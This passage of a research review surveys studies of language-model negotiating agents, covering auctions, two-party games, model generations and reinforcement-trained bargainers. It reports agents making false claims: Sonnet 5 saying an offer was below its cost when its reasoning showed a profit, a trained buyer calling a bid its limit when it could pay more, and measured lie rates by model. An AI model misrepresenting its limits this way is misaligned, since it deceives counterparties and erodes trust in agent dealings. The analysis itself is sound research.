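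Nine of the ten models' markets realised a smaller share of the possible gains with full information. The share fell from 94.6% to 64.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, from 97.4% to 62.1% for Grok 4.7, and from 98.9% to 91.0% for GPT-5.1. Claude Sonnet 5 lost less than two points. These shares are not deal rates, because a failed trade lowers them more when the buyer and seller had more to gain from it.

The auction had paired the right traders. If every worthwhile pair had traded, each model would have realised more than 99% of the gains. The trades failed because the bids were below the asking prices. When given exact figures, every model set asking prices further above its costs as a seller, and every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash bid further below its values as a buyer.

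The bicycle example shows how this can happen. The seller knows that the buyer can pay 100 and asks for 85. The buyer knows that the seller needs only 60 and bids 75. Either price would have suited both of them, but the sale fails and they lose the whole gain of 40. This is Nash's demand game, with each party asking for more than half of the gain. A trader without exact figures can't tell how large the gain is and may ask for less to be safe. Consistent with this, the damage from full information was concentrated in markets where even the least valuable worthwhile trade had a large gain to divide. Where that gain was small, several models completed more trades with full information.

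The effect also appears when different models face each other. Erdogan and colleagues tested six such pairings in the auction, and full information reduced the gains in all six, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points.

### The same information between two parties

In the study's two-party games, a buyer and a seller exchange offers over two, four or six messages, and the last message can only accept or refuse. A deal was possible in every game, and the parties tended to reach one more often with full information than with limited information. With four messages, full information raised GPT-5.1's deal rate from 70% to 93.3%. With six, it raised Grok 4.7's from 80% to 100%. Even with limited information, both parties knew that some price would profit them both, so the failed negotiations were not sensible decisions to give up. Each rate comes from only 30 negotiations.

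The deals became more lopsided. Erdogan and colleagues score each outcome as four times the product of the two parties' surplus shares, so an equal split scores 1, a 95-to-5 split scores 0.19, and no deal scores 0. The average score for closed deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24 for GPT-5.1 and from 0.89 to 0.17 for Grok 4.7.

In these games, the overall score at six messages, with failed deals counted as zero, rose for seven of the ten models under full information, when they knew the other side's limit. Claude Opus 5.5, which did very badly in the auction, was one of the seven. In the deals it closed, it split the surplus fairly evenly, with an average score of 0.92.

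The auction and the two-party games probably differ because a party in a two-party game sees a greedy demand and can still accept it. Greedy demands in those games usually lead to an unequal deal rather than no deal.

A two-message game is an ultimatum game, and with full information GPT-5.1 played close to the textbook prediction. As a seller it got 97.3% of the surplus when it made the offer and 0.4% when it received one. The same model offered 45% in the experiment based on Indian villages. Erdogan instructed the model to maximise its own gain in these games, which probably explains much of the difference.

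GPT-5.1 also sometimes withdrew concessions in its last offer. In the six-message games, the fifth message is the last one that can contain an offer, so the other side can only accept it or lose the deal. With full information, 17 of 30 negotiations between copies of the model reached that point, and in 13 of them the last offer asked for more than the same agent's previous one. With limited information, 5 negotiations got that far and 2 had an increase. The two conditions aren't directly comparable, because the information also affects which negotiations are still unsettled by the fifth message.

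In one transcript, a final offer failed even though both sides would have gained from it. GPT-5.1 was buying something worth 26.6 to it from Claude Sonnet 5, whose cost was 22.4, and neither knew the other's limit. GPT-5.1 offered 23.3 and then 25. Sonnet asked for 45 and then 34, and claimed that 25 was below its cost, although it had worked out in its private reasoning that 25 would earn it a profit of 2.6. GPT-5.1 then offered 26 and called it the best it could do, which was nearly true. Sonnet refused, again claiming the price was below its cost, and gave up a gain of 3.6. It may have begun to treat its own false claim as true. Erdogan and colleagues warn against inferring an intent to deceive from the exchange.

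All the main runs used a low reasoning-effort setting, whereas TERMS-Bench used the highest available. Some of the auction losses might shrink if the models reasoned longer about what the other traders would do.

### Warmth, dominance and impasse

Erdogan and colleagues changed what the agents knew, while a competition run from MIT let people change how agents behaved. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) recruited 278 participants, who wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents then negotiated with each other 180,098 times, over a rental contract, a job contract, and the price of a table or a chair.

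GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and an understanding of the other side's needs) and for dominance (firmness and advocacy of one's own interests). Agents with warmer instructions reached deals significantly more often. They earned fewer points than colder agents in the deals that closed, but more points overall because they had fewer impasses.

Vaccaro and colleagues report that dominant agents got more out of the deals they closed. They also report that these agents were prone to impasse, but the evidence for this is less clear, because in their results dominance significantly affected only how much value an agent claimed.

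In the transcripts, questions, gratitude and positive language were associated with agreement, and long conversations with impasse. Dominant agents had longer conversations, possibly because they were less willing to compromise. The association between length and impasse is weak evidence that long conversations cause impasse. Negotiations stop when the agents reach a deal and otherwise continue until somebody quits or the turns run out, so failures would tend to be longer even if length did no harm.

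The effect of warmth is similarly hard to isolate. An instruction to understand the other side's needs may also make an agent more willing to concede, so the concessions could be producing the deals rather than the thank-yous. Separating the two would require giving agents the same prices to offer and varying only the wording. TERMS-Bench does this for the counterpart's messages, but the agents under test gained less when the counterpart's tone was informative than when it was neutral.

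### Deadlock rates side by side

These are the rates for feasible cases, including rates from three studies discussed in earlier sections. For the two-party games, the arrow points from limited to full information.

| Setting | Feasible cases without a deal | How they failed |
|---|---|---|
| TERMS-Bench, twelve newer models | 0.1% to 4.9% | Mostly, the counterpart left because the agent's price was still beyond its limit |
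| TERMS-Bench, GPT-4o-mini | 47.8% | The agent quit |
| TERMS-Bench, 1% script | 7.8% | The counterpart left |
| Yale tournament, all pairings | 6.1% | Slow concessions and early exits, according to the researchers |
| Supply contracts, self-play | 1.1% | The rounds ran out |
| Two-party game, GPT-5.1, four messages | 30% → 6.7% | Too few messages or a refused last offer |
| Two-party game, Grok 4.7, six messages | 20% → 0% | Too few messages or a refused last offer |
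| One proposal, three votes | 90%, or 48% with a count of who gains | The only offer left one party worse off |

Each row has its own rules, so the rates do not rank the models. In settings where capable models had about ten rounds, the overall rate was always below 7%. The high rates come from an old model, from very short exchanges, and from a game with only one offer.

The cause of failure that matters most for the commitment-race argument is both sides sticking to incompatible demands. The failed trades in the auction are the clearest examples, but the rules prevented traders from changing their demands, so these failures can't show whether they would have held out by choice. GLM-5.1's lost sales are better evidence of chosen firmness, although only one side was firm and the other followed a formula.

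Expired rounds are harder to interpret because time can run out while agents are still making progress. In one four-message game between copies of Claude Sonnet 5, the seller's cost was 35 and the buyer's limit was 41.4. The seller asked for 70 and then 55. Another cut of 15 would have brought the price to 40, which both could accept, but the seller had no offers left. The recorded outcome would have been the same if the seller had repeated 70.

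In the Yale tournament, early exit explains all of GPT-4o-mini's failures and perhaps some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. It also explains many of the lost deals in AgoraBench, where sellers quit before a steadily rising bid became attractive. Unlike agents in a standoff, these agents left while the negotiation was still open, so a longer time limit wouldn't fix the problem.

### Deals lost to the rules

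Some negotiations fail because an agent makes an invalid move. The Sonnet game above ended with one when the buyer accepted the price of 55, even though it had worked out in its reasoning that it would lose 13.6 and should refuse. A safeguard blocked the sale. Sonnet made 13 such attempts in 270 negotiations, and in 11 of them it had concluded in its written reasoning that it should do the opposite. None occurred when it had full information. The mistake didn't prevent a deal in this game, because a correct refusal would also have ended the talks.

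*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) describes a tournament with much harsher rules, set in a simulated freight market. Shippers and carriers negotiated the price of transport, with every shipper talking to every carrier at once. Each side had six turns. An agent that made an illegal offer immediately forfeited that negotiation, as if it had rejected the deal.

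An ordinary opening anchor can break the rules here. On a route with a reference price of $2,000, a carrier must ask for between $1,850 and $2,150. A carrier that opened at $3,000, planning to come down, would lose the customer with its first message. Raising a price after lowering it is also a forfeit, so the reversals that GPT-4o-mini made as a buyer in AgoraBench would have ended the talks. If only outcomes are recorded, these forfeits look the same as refusals to compromise.

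The tournament tested nine language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters against programs built specially for negotiation. Deepseek-r1:70b failed most often, ending up with a trading partner in only 2.5% of cases. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues attribute this to a time limit of 90 seconds per response. The model was too large for the memory of the workstation's single graphics card, so it ran slowly and kept missing the limit.

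That 2.5% is a match rate, so it can't go in the table of deadlocks. After the negotiations, a matching procedure used the agreed prices to assign each shipper at most one carrier. An agent could therefore close a deal and still lose its partner to a rival with a better price. One program, trained by reinforcement learning without any rivals, found a partner 62% of the time as a carrier in a balanced market and 16% of the time when shippers were scarce. Its training had finished before the tournament began, so the drop reflects the change in competition and doesn't show that the program became more stubborn.

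## Do more capable models make firmer demands?

Firmer demands could mean that a more capable model opens further from what the other side can accept, gives up less of its bargaining room afterwards, or loses more deals by holding out. A model can do one without the others. In the Yale tournament, o3 opened highest of the sellers but also conceded fastest and closed the most sales. In TERMS-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 held its price while GPT-5.4 tended to accept the other side's, though both are frontier models of about the same age.

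Comparing models from different companies can't show whether more capable models make firmer demands, because those models also differ in training. The most useful studies keep the bargaining rules fixed and change only the model's generation, size or amount of reasoning. Most of these studies report how much an agent won but include little about how it bargained.

### Four generations of GPT

In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft trained a small model to negotiate. For comparison, they ran four GPT models with no extra negotiation training through the same six games.

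Two of the games are about price. In Craigslist, the parties bargain over an item from a real listing, and an agent's score is its share of the gap between the buyer's target price and the listing price. In Marketplace, the agent always buys, a deal is always possible, and the agent's score is its share of the surplus, or zero if there is no deal. The table includes the small model before its training.

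| Model | Craigslist | Marketplace | Average of all six games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 0.318 | 0.174 | 0.389 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.540 | 0.804 | 0.625 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.607 | 0.767 | 0.619 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.577 | 0.727 | 0.613 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.746 | 0.985 | 0.708 |

The large models beat the small one easily, but among the GPT models the scores rise unevenly. On Marketplace they fell twice before they jumped, and the six-game average barely moved until GPT-5.5. Some of the small differences may be noise. Hua and colleagues give no margins of error for the GPT models. When they tested their small models repeatedly on Craigslist, the standard deviations reached 0.028, almost as large as the drop from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. The jump to GPT-5.5 is much too large to be noise.

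These scores don't show how GPT-5.5 made its gain, because they are average gains, which multiply the deal rate by the average share won in the deals that closed. GPT-5.2, for example, could have scored 5% less than GPT-5.1 on Craigslist by bargaining more softly and conceding a little more in every negotiation. It could also have got the same score without being softer, by winning the same share per deal and closing 5% fewer deals, or by winning a larger share and closing even fewer.

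GPT-5.5's average score of 0.985 on Marketplace means that it closed at least 98.5% of its purchases, since no deal can score more than 1 and a failure scores 0. Whatever tactics it used, they almost never caused a deadlock. It must also have taken an average of at least 98.5% of the surplus in the deals it closed. In the bicycle sale, a 98.5% share would mean buying at 60.60 from a seller who needed 60.

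But a seller who can be brought down that far is a poor test of what happens when the other side refuses to move. The Craigslist score of 0.746 leaves much more room for failed deals. If failures score zero there too, GPT-5.5 could have lost up to a quarter of its deals and still averaged 0.746.

### Against business students, and against other models

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) set a harder test by having GPT-5 negotiate with students finishing an MBA course in negotiation at an elite American business school. In one case, the student was selling a property to GPT-5, and price was the only issue. Over a balanced set of 68 deals, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus. About 8% of all sessions ended without a deal.

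GPT-5 clearly did well, but part of the percentage gap between it and the students may come from its role as the buyer. The students always sold, and no pairs of students bargained over the same property for comparison. In some sessions, GPT-5 had a scaffold, a set of extra steps that made it track what the other side seemed to want and plan each round. Its share was somewhat higher with the scaffold, but the difference was not significant.

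The advantage disappeared when the parties negotiated a job offer with seven issues, such as salary and start date. The students, who had just been coached on this kind of case, took 53.8% of the surplus against GPT-5 with its scaffold, but that lead was not significant either.

Zhu and colleagues also had 13 models negotiate with each other in three cases. GPT-5 was clearly the best at haggling over a single price. Across all three cases it reached a deal 96.1% of the time, second only to Grok-4.1-fast at 96.5%. ERNIE-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached deals least often, at 78.9% and 84.3%, and neither was a leading bargainer. If strong models were winning by refusing to budge, we would expect GPT-5 to have lost more deals than it did.

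The screening of the models weakens this evidence a little, because it may have excluded models with a serious deadlock problem. To enter the main experiment, a model had to show that it could walk away when no good deal existed and close a deal when one did. The deal rates also count a negotiation as failed if the two agents' final written terms don't match, which has nothing to do with firmness.

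*PieArena* tests three GPT generations under the same rules, which makes the change between them easier to interpret. Copies of each model negotiated a job contract in which both sides could gain by conceding issues they cared about less in return for those they cared about more. GPT-4.1 achieved 80.5% of the greatest possible joint gain, GPT-5 achieved 96.0% and GPT-5.2 achieved 92.4%. Pairs of students averaged 87.4%. If GPT-5's average counts failed negotiations as zero, its copies failed to agree at most 4% of the time.

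The newer models were also far better at arithmetic. GPT-4.1's calculations were correct in 5.4% of cases, GPT-5's in 99.6% and GPT-5.2's in 100%. Grok's accuracy rose from 15.3% in its third version to 93.5% in its fourth. An agent that can't work out what an offer is worth may refuse a good one or accept a bad one, and its refusal would look like stubbornness to the other side. Better arithmetic may therefore explain some of the difference in how more capable models bargain.

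The study's six behavioural measures are arithmetic, lying, following the required output format, respecting the agent's own reservation price, reaching deals, and reputation (a score for how an agent comes across). None of them covers where an agent opened or how far it moved, so GPT-5's 60.3% could have come from a hard opening, slow concessions or a good guess about the student's limit.

False claims are a common way to make a price seem final. Agents that lied more than their opponents took only a slightly larger share of the surplus. Assuming the lie rate runs from 0 to 1, the difference between never lying and always lying was about 3 percentage points. Agents with a worse reputation than their opponents also took more. A reputation gap of 0.1, roughly the spread between the best-regarded and worst-regarded models, went with about 2 points.

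This looks like a mild sign of harder extraction, but GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had the best reputations of all the models. Lying also did not increase with each generation. Grok-3 lied 16.1% of the time, Grok-4 11.3%, and GPT-5.2 33.9%.

### Letting the same model think

Capability can also come from letting one model reason for longer before it answers. Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues, in *The Price of Thought*, had copies of various models play three dialogue games in English, German and Italian, with reasoning switched on or off. GPT-5 did 31.4% better with reasoning, and its cost rose by nearly 400%, to almost five times as much. (An owner might pay that to negotiate over a house and not over a bicycle.)

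The game closest to haggling is Deal or No Deal. Two players have private values for a few items. They talk for up to five turns, then play Nash's demand game: each submits a list of what it wants without seeing the other's, and both get nothing if the lists claim more than is available.

In one example, two players divide a book, two hats and two balls. The first values each ball at 4 points, each hat at 1 and the book at 0. The second values the book at 6 and every other item at 1. They agree that the first will take the balls and a hat, for 9 points, and the second will take the book and a hat, for 7. If the first player had also asked for the second hat without telling the other, for one more point, both would have ended with zero.

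In English, reasoning raised GPT-5's score in this game from 32.3 to 87.9 out of 100 and GPT-5 mini's from 23.7 to 75.7. Claude 4's score rose from 90.1 to 94.4. Llama 3.3 70B scored 43.5, but a version that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored only 24.3. Those two models differ in training as well as in reasoning, so reasoning may not have caused the lower score.

Reasoning may well prevent incompatible demands, but the scores can't confirm this because they combine the quality of the outcome with the fraction of games that the models played by the rules. One formatting mistake ends play in this game, and a model that reasons may simply make fewer of them. In half of the Deal or No Deal games, the researchers also told the players to maximise their joint total, which removes any motive to be firm. Because this was self-play, the score doesn't show which player yielded.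 The study is good evidence that reasoning helps two agents find a deal worth having, but it doesn't establish whether a selfish agent asks for more when it has more time to think.

### Trading for colleagues

The studies above use invented goods or old listings, while Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used employees' own belongings. The 69 employees each received $100 and told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents then traded in a Slack channel without further human involvement.

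In two of the four runs, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Participants completed about two more deals with Opus. Opus also sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less, which are large differences given the median price of $12. However, the number of deals doesn't show what share of negotiations succeeded, so Opus could have lost some sales by holding out and made up for them by approaching more people.

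In one example that gives opening offers, an Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and got $65 after several buyers bid the price up. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35. Opus didn't need to concede because it had rival buyers. An Opus seller did concede in another sale, where it asked $75 for a broken folding bike, an Opus buyer offered $55, and they split the difference at $65. Haiku sold that bike to the same buyer for $38.

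Prices also depend on how capable the other agent is. Opus sellers averaged $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. Not all of that $5.55 gap comes from bargaining, because the two groups of deals involved different items. When Anthropic compared prices for the same item, having Opus as the buyer saved less than half that amount.

Some participants asked their agents to bargain hard, including one who wrote, "negotiate hard and lowball at first." These participants' items sold for about $6 more, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After allowing for that, the researchers found no significant effect on selling prices, and aggressive buyers didn't pay significantly less either. However, participants chose their own instructions, and people who ask for a tough agent may differ from the rest in what they own and how much they want to sell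 it.

A later experiment, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), addressed that weakness by deliberately varying the instructions. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about their reading, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would like. The researchers then re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model affected the negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

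That fits Project Deal, and it matters to owners who hope to make an agent softer or tougher by adding a sentence to its prompt. It doesn't mean that the better model was firmer. Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortfall to what the agents didn't know about their owners, and less to how they traded. An agent's ranking of the books matched its owner's on 61% of pairs, when chance would give 50%. An agent that knows so little about its owner's preferences may turn down a swap the owner would have loved, and an observer couldn't distinguish that from firm bargaining.

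### Better judgement or harder extraction?

These results support two explanations of how capability affects bargaining. Stronger models may be better at working out what the other side can accept and may concede when that benefits them, so they lose fewer deals. Or they may push for as much as they can get and still reach deals because their opponents have so far given way.

Both accounts predict larger shares, and a high deal rate doesn't distinguish them either. The bicycle seller from the earlier example knows only that the buyer's limit is between 60 and 140. At the best single final price, 100, the seller loses half of the sales and earns 20 on average.

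Now suppose a more capable seller can tell from the conversation which quarter of that range contains the buyer's limit. This seller values money exactly as much as the less capable one.

| Buyer's limit | Best final price | Buyers who accept | Seller's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 80 | 70 | 50% | 5 |
| 80 to 100 | 80 | 100% | 20 |
| 100 to 120 | 100 | 100% | 40 |
| 120 to 140 | 120 | 100% | 60 |

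The deal rate rises from 50% to 87.5%, and the seller's average gain rises from 20 to about 31. The seller's share of the surplus in completed sales also rises, from 67% to 79%, while the buyers' average gain falls slightly, from 10 to about 8. These changes occur because the seller is better informed and uses the information to ask some buyers for less and others for more. The seller would therefore look tougher to someone who saw only the prices paid by the richest buyers, and more accommodating to someone who saw only the deal rate.

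Better judgement should produce a record like GPT-5's in *PieArena*, with large shares and few failures, but so should pushing harder for surplus, as long as few opponents resist. Suppose that some fraction of agents insist on most of the surplus and never back down, while the rest yield to them. If agents meet at random and negotiations fail only when both agents are insistent, the failure rate is the square of that fraction. It is 1% when 10% of agents are insistent, 25% when half are, and 81% when 90% are. Failures would therefore be rare at first even if insistent agents were becoming more common.

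Some evidence counts against this gloomier account. When copies of o3 bargained with each other in the Yale tournament, they hardly ever deadlocked, and copies of GPT-5 lost little of the joint gain in the job contract. The best evidence for the gloomier account is Claude Opus 5.5's losses in the full-information auction, but that auction allowed no concessions. The evidence so far favours the better-judgement explanation, though o3 is an old model and agreement is easier in a job contract with room for trade-offs than in a negotiation over a single price.

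### What else changes with the model

Hua and colleagues found that frontier models routinely abandon a contested position after limited resistance, which is a reason to doubt that current models bargain hard at all. They attribute this to training in which companies reward models for being open, agreeable and eager to reach consensus. Those traits suit most users, but not someone selling a house. GPT-5.5's near-perfect purchases on Marketplace seem hard to reconcile with this finding, unless its opponents gave way even more quickly.

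If assistant training matters that much, it makes every comparison between model generations harder to interpret. A company can change a model's manner between releases without changing its intelligence. Such a change might explain GPT-5.2's lower scores and part of GPT-5.5's gain. The newer models may also have been trained on more text about the games, since researchers published Deal or No Deal in 2017 and the Craigslist task in 2018.

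The effect of capability is also hard to separate from the effect of reasoning. GPT-4.1 answers directly, while GPT-5 can reason first, so GPT-5's much better arithmetic may come more from reasoning than from general improvements in the model. The two effects are even harder to separate when comparing results across studies, because their reasoning settings differ.

Prompts can also create a false trend. If a prompt recommends aggressive openings, as the Yale tournament's did, a stronger model may make more extreme opening offers only because it follows the advice better. Anthropic's finding that the model mattered more than the instructions eases this concern somewhat, but only for its own models and markets.

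### Separating the two accounts

The existing studies don't test several generations of one model family against an opponent that holds to a final offer. A researcher could have four GPT models, with the newest run at several levels of reasoning, each sell the bicycle to two scripted buyers. One buyer raises its offer steadily to its limit of 100. The other raises its offer to 75 and then repeats it until time runs out, starting to repeat early enough for the seller to notice.

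Stronger models should earn more from the buyer that keeps raising its offer, whether they have better judgement or just extract harder. The results should differ with the buyer stuck at 75. A seller with good judgement tries for more, finds that the buyer won't move, and accepts 75 for a gain of 15. A hard extractor keeps asking for 90 and loses the sale. If deadlocks with the stuck buyer become rarer from one generation to the next, models are gaining judgement. If deadlocks become more common while earnings from the other buyer rise, models are becoming harder extractors.

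Some sellers should have a minimum price of 80 instead of 60, so that refusing an offer of 75 is correct. Otherwise a model that accepts every offer would appear to choose well. The researcher should run every negotiation under both a plain prompt and one that asks for hard bargaining, and record the opening price, how much the seller conceded (including in failed negotiations), and whether it kept to any price it called final.

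The models should then play each other in every combination of old and new. If newer models push harder for a larger share, deals should fail most often when two of the newest models meet. Detecting this pattern would take many more negotiations per pairing than most studies run. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in deadlocks from 2% to 5%, a researcher needs roughly 600 negotiations in which a deal is possible for each of the two pairings compared. *PieArena* ran six negotiations per scenario for each ordered pair of different models, which was enough to rank the models but far too few to detect such a rise in any one pairing.

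## How do opening demands change when a model is trained to negotiate?

Comparing a model before and after it is trained to negotiate shows the effect of training more clearly than comparing successive generations of models, which differ in many ways. Three teams made this comparison in 2026 using reinforcement learning, in which a model plays thousands of negotiations and a program adjusts it towards the play that earned a higher reward. Most of the trained models opened with more ambitious prices or proposed concrete terms sooner, and they got better deals. Nearly all of them still made concessions afterwards.

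### A buyer that bid too low, then recovered

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba, to haggle as a buyer of Amazon products. The seller was a copy of the model without this training. Each side could send six messages, and neither knew the other's limit. The researchers blocked seller offers below cost so the buyer couldn't profit from the seller's mistakes.

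When a negotiation ended in a deal, the buyer's reward was

R = (B − P) / |B − C|,

where B is the buyer's budget, C is the seller's cost and P is the final price. In a feasible case, R is simply the buyer's surplus share. For the bicycle, a price of 85 would earn the buyer 0.375, and a price of 65 would earn 0.875. Ending without a deal earned 0. If the seller's cost was above the buyer's budget, every possible deal had a negative reward, so the right move was to leave. Bidding above the budget or breaking the required format ended the talks with a reward of −1.

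In each iteration of training, the buyer bargained over 64 products, eight times each. The program then reinforced the attempts that had worked better than the others for the same product. Training lasted 60 iterations, or about 31,000 negotiations, and Liu and colleagues divide it into four phases.

Before training, the buyer opened close to its full budget. Over the first 12 iterations, it learned that lower prices brought higher rewards, and its first offers dropped steeply. Between iterations 12 and 20, its first offers reached a temporary low, and the deal rate fell to its lowest point of the run. The reward stopped rising because the excellent prices in the few deals that closed only made up for the zero reward from failed deals. From iteration 20 to 30, the buyer raised its first offers slightly and the deal rate recovered. After that, the first offers fell again, but the deal rate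 stayed at about 90%.

Low openings went with many deadlocks the first time and few the second, so the openings alone can't explain the failures. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop in deadlocks to persuasion, saying the buyer had learned to keep the seller talking and bring the price down over a longer conversation. They may be right, but they didn't hold the buyer's prices fixed while changing its words, and better-timed price increases could have had the same effect. The paper's appendix also complicates their explanation, since conversations in feasible cases settled at a shorter length than they had reached during the deadlock phase.

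How the failed talks ended is also unclear. The paper describes sellers who kept walking away, but also conversations that dragged on as both sides repeated themselves. Some talks may have failed because one side left, and others because they ran out of turns.

One pair of transcripts shows how much training changed the buyer's bargaining over a cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. The untrained buyer opened at $50, then offered $56 and said this was its maximum, and the seller accepted. The trained buyer opened at $10, which the seller couldn't accept, then offered $25 and then $30. The seller accepted $30, which gave the trained buyer 79% of the surplus, compared with none for the untrained buyer.

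### Tougher sellers

Liu and colleagues then tested the buyer on 128 products it had not seen, against its usual opponent, against GPT-5.4 and against three sellers told to be difficult. Each table entry gives the deal rate, then the average reward.

| Seller | Untrained buyer | Trained buyer | GPT-5.4 as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual opponent | 73.4%, 0.01 | 92.0%, 0.77 | 91.8%, 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.5%, −0.27 | 75.0%, 0.41 | 91.4%, 0.18 |
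| Begging | 59.4%, −0.02 | 76.6%, 0.70 | 89.3%, 0.38 |
| Insulting | 35.4%, −0.16 | 73.2%, 0.50 | 63.7%, 0.23 |
| Stubborn | 0.8%, −0.37 | 40.0%, 0.12 | 6.6%, 0.03 |

(The paper prints two sets of rewards for GPT-5.4 against the insulting and stubborn sellers. These are the higher ones.)

After training, the buyer demanded more from its usual opponent and also closed more deals. The untrained buyer had closed fewer because its generous opening offers left it almost no room to concede, and because it bid above its budget in about 10% of negotiations, which the trained buyer almost never did.

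The downside of tough openings was clearer when GPT-5.4 was the seller. The trained buyer failed to reach a deal in a quarter of these negotiations, compared with fewer than a tenth when GPT-5.4 was the buyer. The trained buyer still earned more than twice as much on average, so an owner who cared only about savings would prefer it, but sellers and anyone counting lost deals would not.

The stubborn seller, which was instructed to refuse almost every offer and hold out for the maximum, is the best test of whether the trained buyer had become rigid. The buyer made a deal in 40% of these negotiations, about six times as often as GPT-5.4. Its average reward implies that it kept roughly 30% of the surplus in those deals, compared with 84% against its usual opponent. It seems to have paid much more when the seller wouldn't budge, as a flexible buyer with a low opening offer should.

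In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a seller that negotiated with several buyers in separate private chats and had too few messages to bargain fully with all of them. General-purpose models tended to fix on the highest early bid. The trained seller again went through several stages and learned to use price anchors and probe for buyers with bigger budgets. If it refuses to lower its price for one buyer, it may be saving its messages for another buyer, and it can still make a sale, so an abandoned conversation in this market isn't necessarily a deadlock.

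### Imitation taught the low opening

Reinforcement learning alone doesn't always teach a model to open low. In each of their six games, Hua and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-4B, a small model, only for the outcome and gave it no reward if time ran out.

On the Craigslist task, reinforcement learning alone failed to improve the buyer. It can only strengthen behavior that a model already tries sometimes, and the untrained buyer hardly ever opened with a low offer. Hua and colleagues therefore started with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example negotiations, then used reinforcement learning.

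They report each offer relative to the gap between the buyer's target and the listing price. The table applies their averages to an item with a listing price of $275 and a buyer's target of $209.

| Buyer | First offer | Second | Third | Fourth | Openings below target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | $212 | $232 | $236 | $239 | 3% |
| After fine-tuning | $129 | $189 | $204 | $205 | 71% |
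| After reinforcement learning too | $111 | $161 | $194 | $210 | 78% |

Most of the change in openings came from imitation. Fine-tuning raised the share of openings below the target from 3% to 71%. Reinforcement learning added only 7 percentage points, but it lowered the average opening by another $18 in this example.

Over four offers, the final buyer raised its offer by an average of $98, compared with $76 for the buyer trained only by imitation and $27 for the untrained one. Hua and colleagues describe the final buyer as conceding more slowly, and its second and third offers were lower than the imitating buyer's. But it added another $15 in its fourth offer, while the imitating buyer added about a dollar. These averages need some caution because only longer negotiations reached a fourth offer.

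The buyer also probably didn't expect to pay $111, because any price at or below the target earned the full reward. A deal at $111 would have earned no more than one at $209, so the low opening was useful only as room to concede. In a negotiation with these same two prices, the untrained buyer opened at $209 and paid $275. The trained buyer offered $150 and $165, turned down $250 and accepted $190.

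The change was even larger in Marketplace, where the buyer has a true reservation price, the most it can pay. The buyer's average first offer fell from 95.6% of that price to 36.1%, while the average score rose from 0.174 to 0.838. By the same arithmetic as for GPT-5.5, the trained buyer must have closed at least 83.8% of its purchases, so its low openings lost it fewer than one in six deals.

Training lowered the buyer's opening offers, but it also almost entirely stopped the buyer from revealing private price information. Before training, the buyer revealed its reservation price or budget in 62% of its first messages in Marketplace and mentioned its private target in 52.7% of its messages on Craigslist. Some of the improvement that looks like anchoring may therefore come from withholding this information.

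The buyer may also have become a better judge of its counterpart. In a separate experiment without reinforcement learning, Hua and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples from GPT-5.2 that included guesses about what the other side wanted and how it would respond. On Craigslist, this buyer scored 0.552, compared with 0.445 for one trained on the same kind of examples without the guesses. The trained versions that were better at predicting the other side's next move also tended to negotiate better, but being good at inferring what the other side wanted made little difference.

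Some habits carried over to games the model had not trained on. Training a buyer only on Craigslist raised its Marketplace score from 0.174 to 0.491, and training on Marketplace also helped on Craigslist. But Marketplace training lowered the score in a five-issue job negotiation from 0.479 to 0.371. A tactic that works for a single price might poorly suit a contract in which the parties can trade one term for another, although the scores don't show which habit caused the drop.

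### "Final offer" as a phrase

The Craigslist buyer learned to open low through imitation and to sound final through reinforcement learning. Phrases such as "final offer" and "firm limit" rose to 13.3% of its messages. In a second count in the same paper, firm language was at 3% both before training and after fine-tuning, then rose to 23% after reinforcement learning. Hua and colleagues don't explain why their two figures for the trained buyer differ, but the rise is large by either count.

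The buyer also became politer. It used courteous phrases in 15% of its messages after fine-tuning and in 51% after reinforcement learning, which was roughly the rate before any training. A typical message probably thanked the seller and then declared a limit.

Firm language also grew in two other games, from 1% to 11% of messages when the model divided camping supplies and from 2% to 43% in the job negotiation. In Deal or No Deal, however, it fell from 23% of messages after fine-tuning to 2% after reinforcement learning, while failed negotiations fell from 4.5% to 0.5%. This shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always increase firm language, but one game can't establish that using less of it is why fewer negotiations failed.

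Hua and colleagues did not check whether the buyer kept to the offers it called final. Its offers on Craigslist rose on average through the fourth, so it was not generally refusing to move. It could still have held firm whenever it said it would, if it said so mostly in the last message or in a minority of negotiations.

Liu's cologne transcript shows that such a phrase can reveal little about a bargainer's real limit. When the trained buyer offered $30, it said, "I can go no higher. That's my best offer." It could have paid another $26, and its private reasoning described the bid as a "strong pressure point". Three messages earlier, the seller had also said it couldn't go below $30, although its cost was $23.24. The seller accepted the bid, so the transcript doesn't show whether the buyer would have offered $31.

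Training might produce this kind of language if a false final offer sometimes wins a concession and the buyer can abandon it without penalty when it doesn't. Reinforcement learning will then strengthen the false offer, even if the buyer never becomes less willing to pay. The Craigslist buyer only had to write a sentence, whereas Schelling's house buyer had to place a bet that would cost him money if he gave in.

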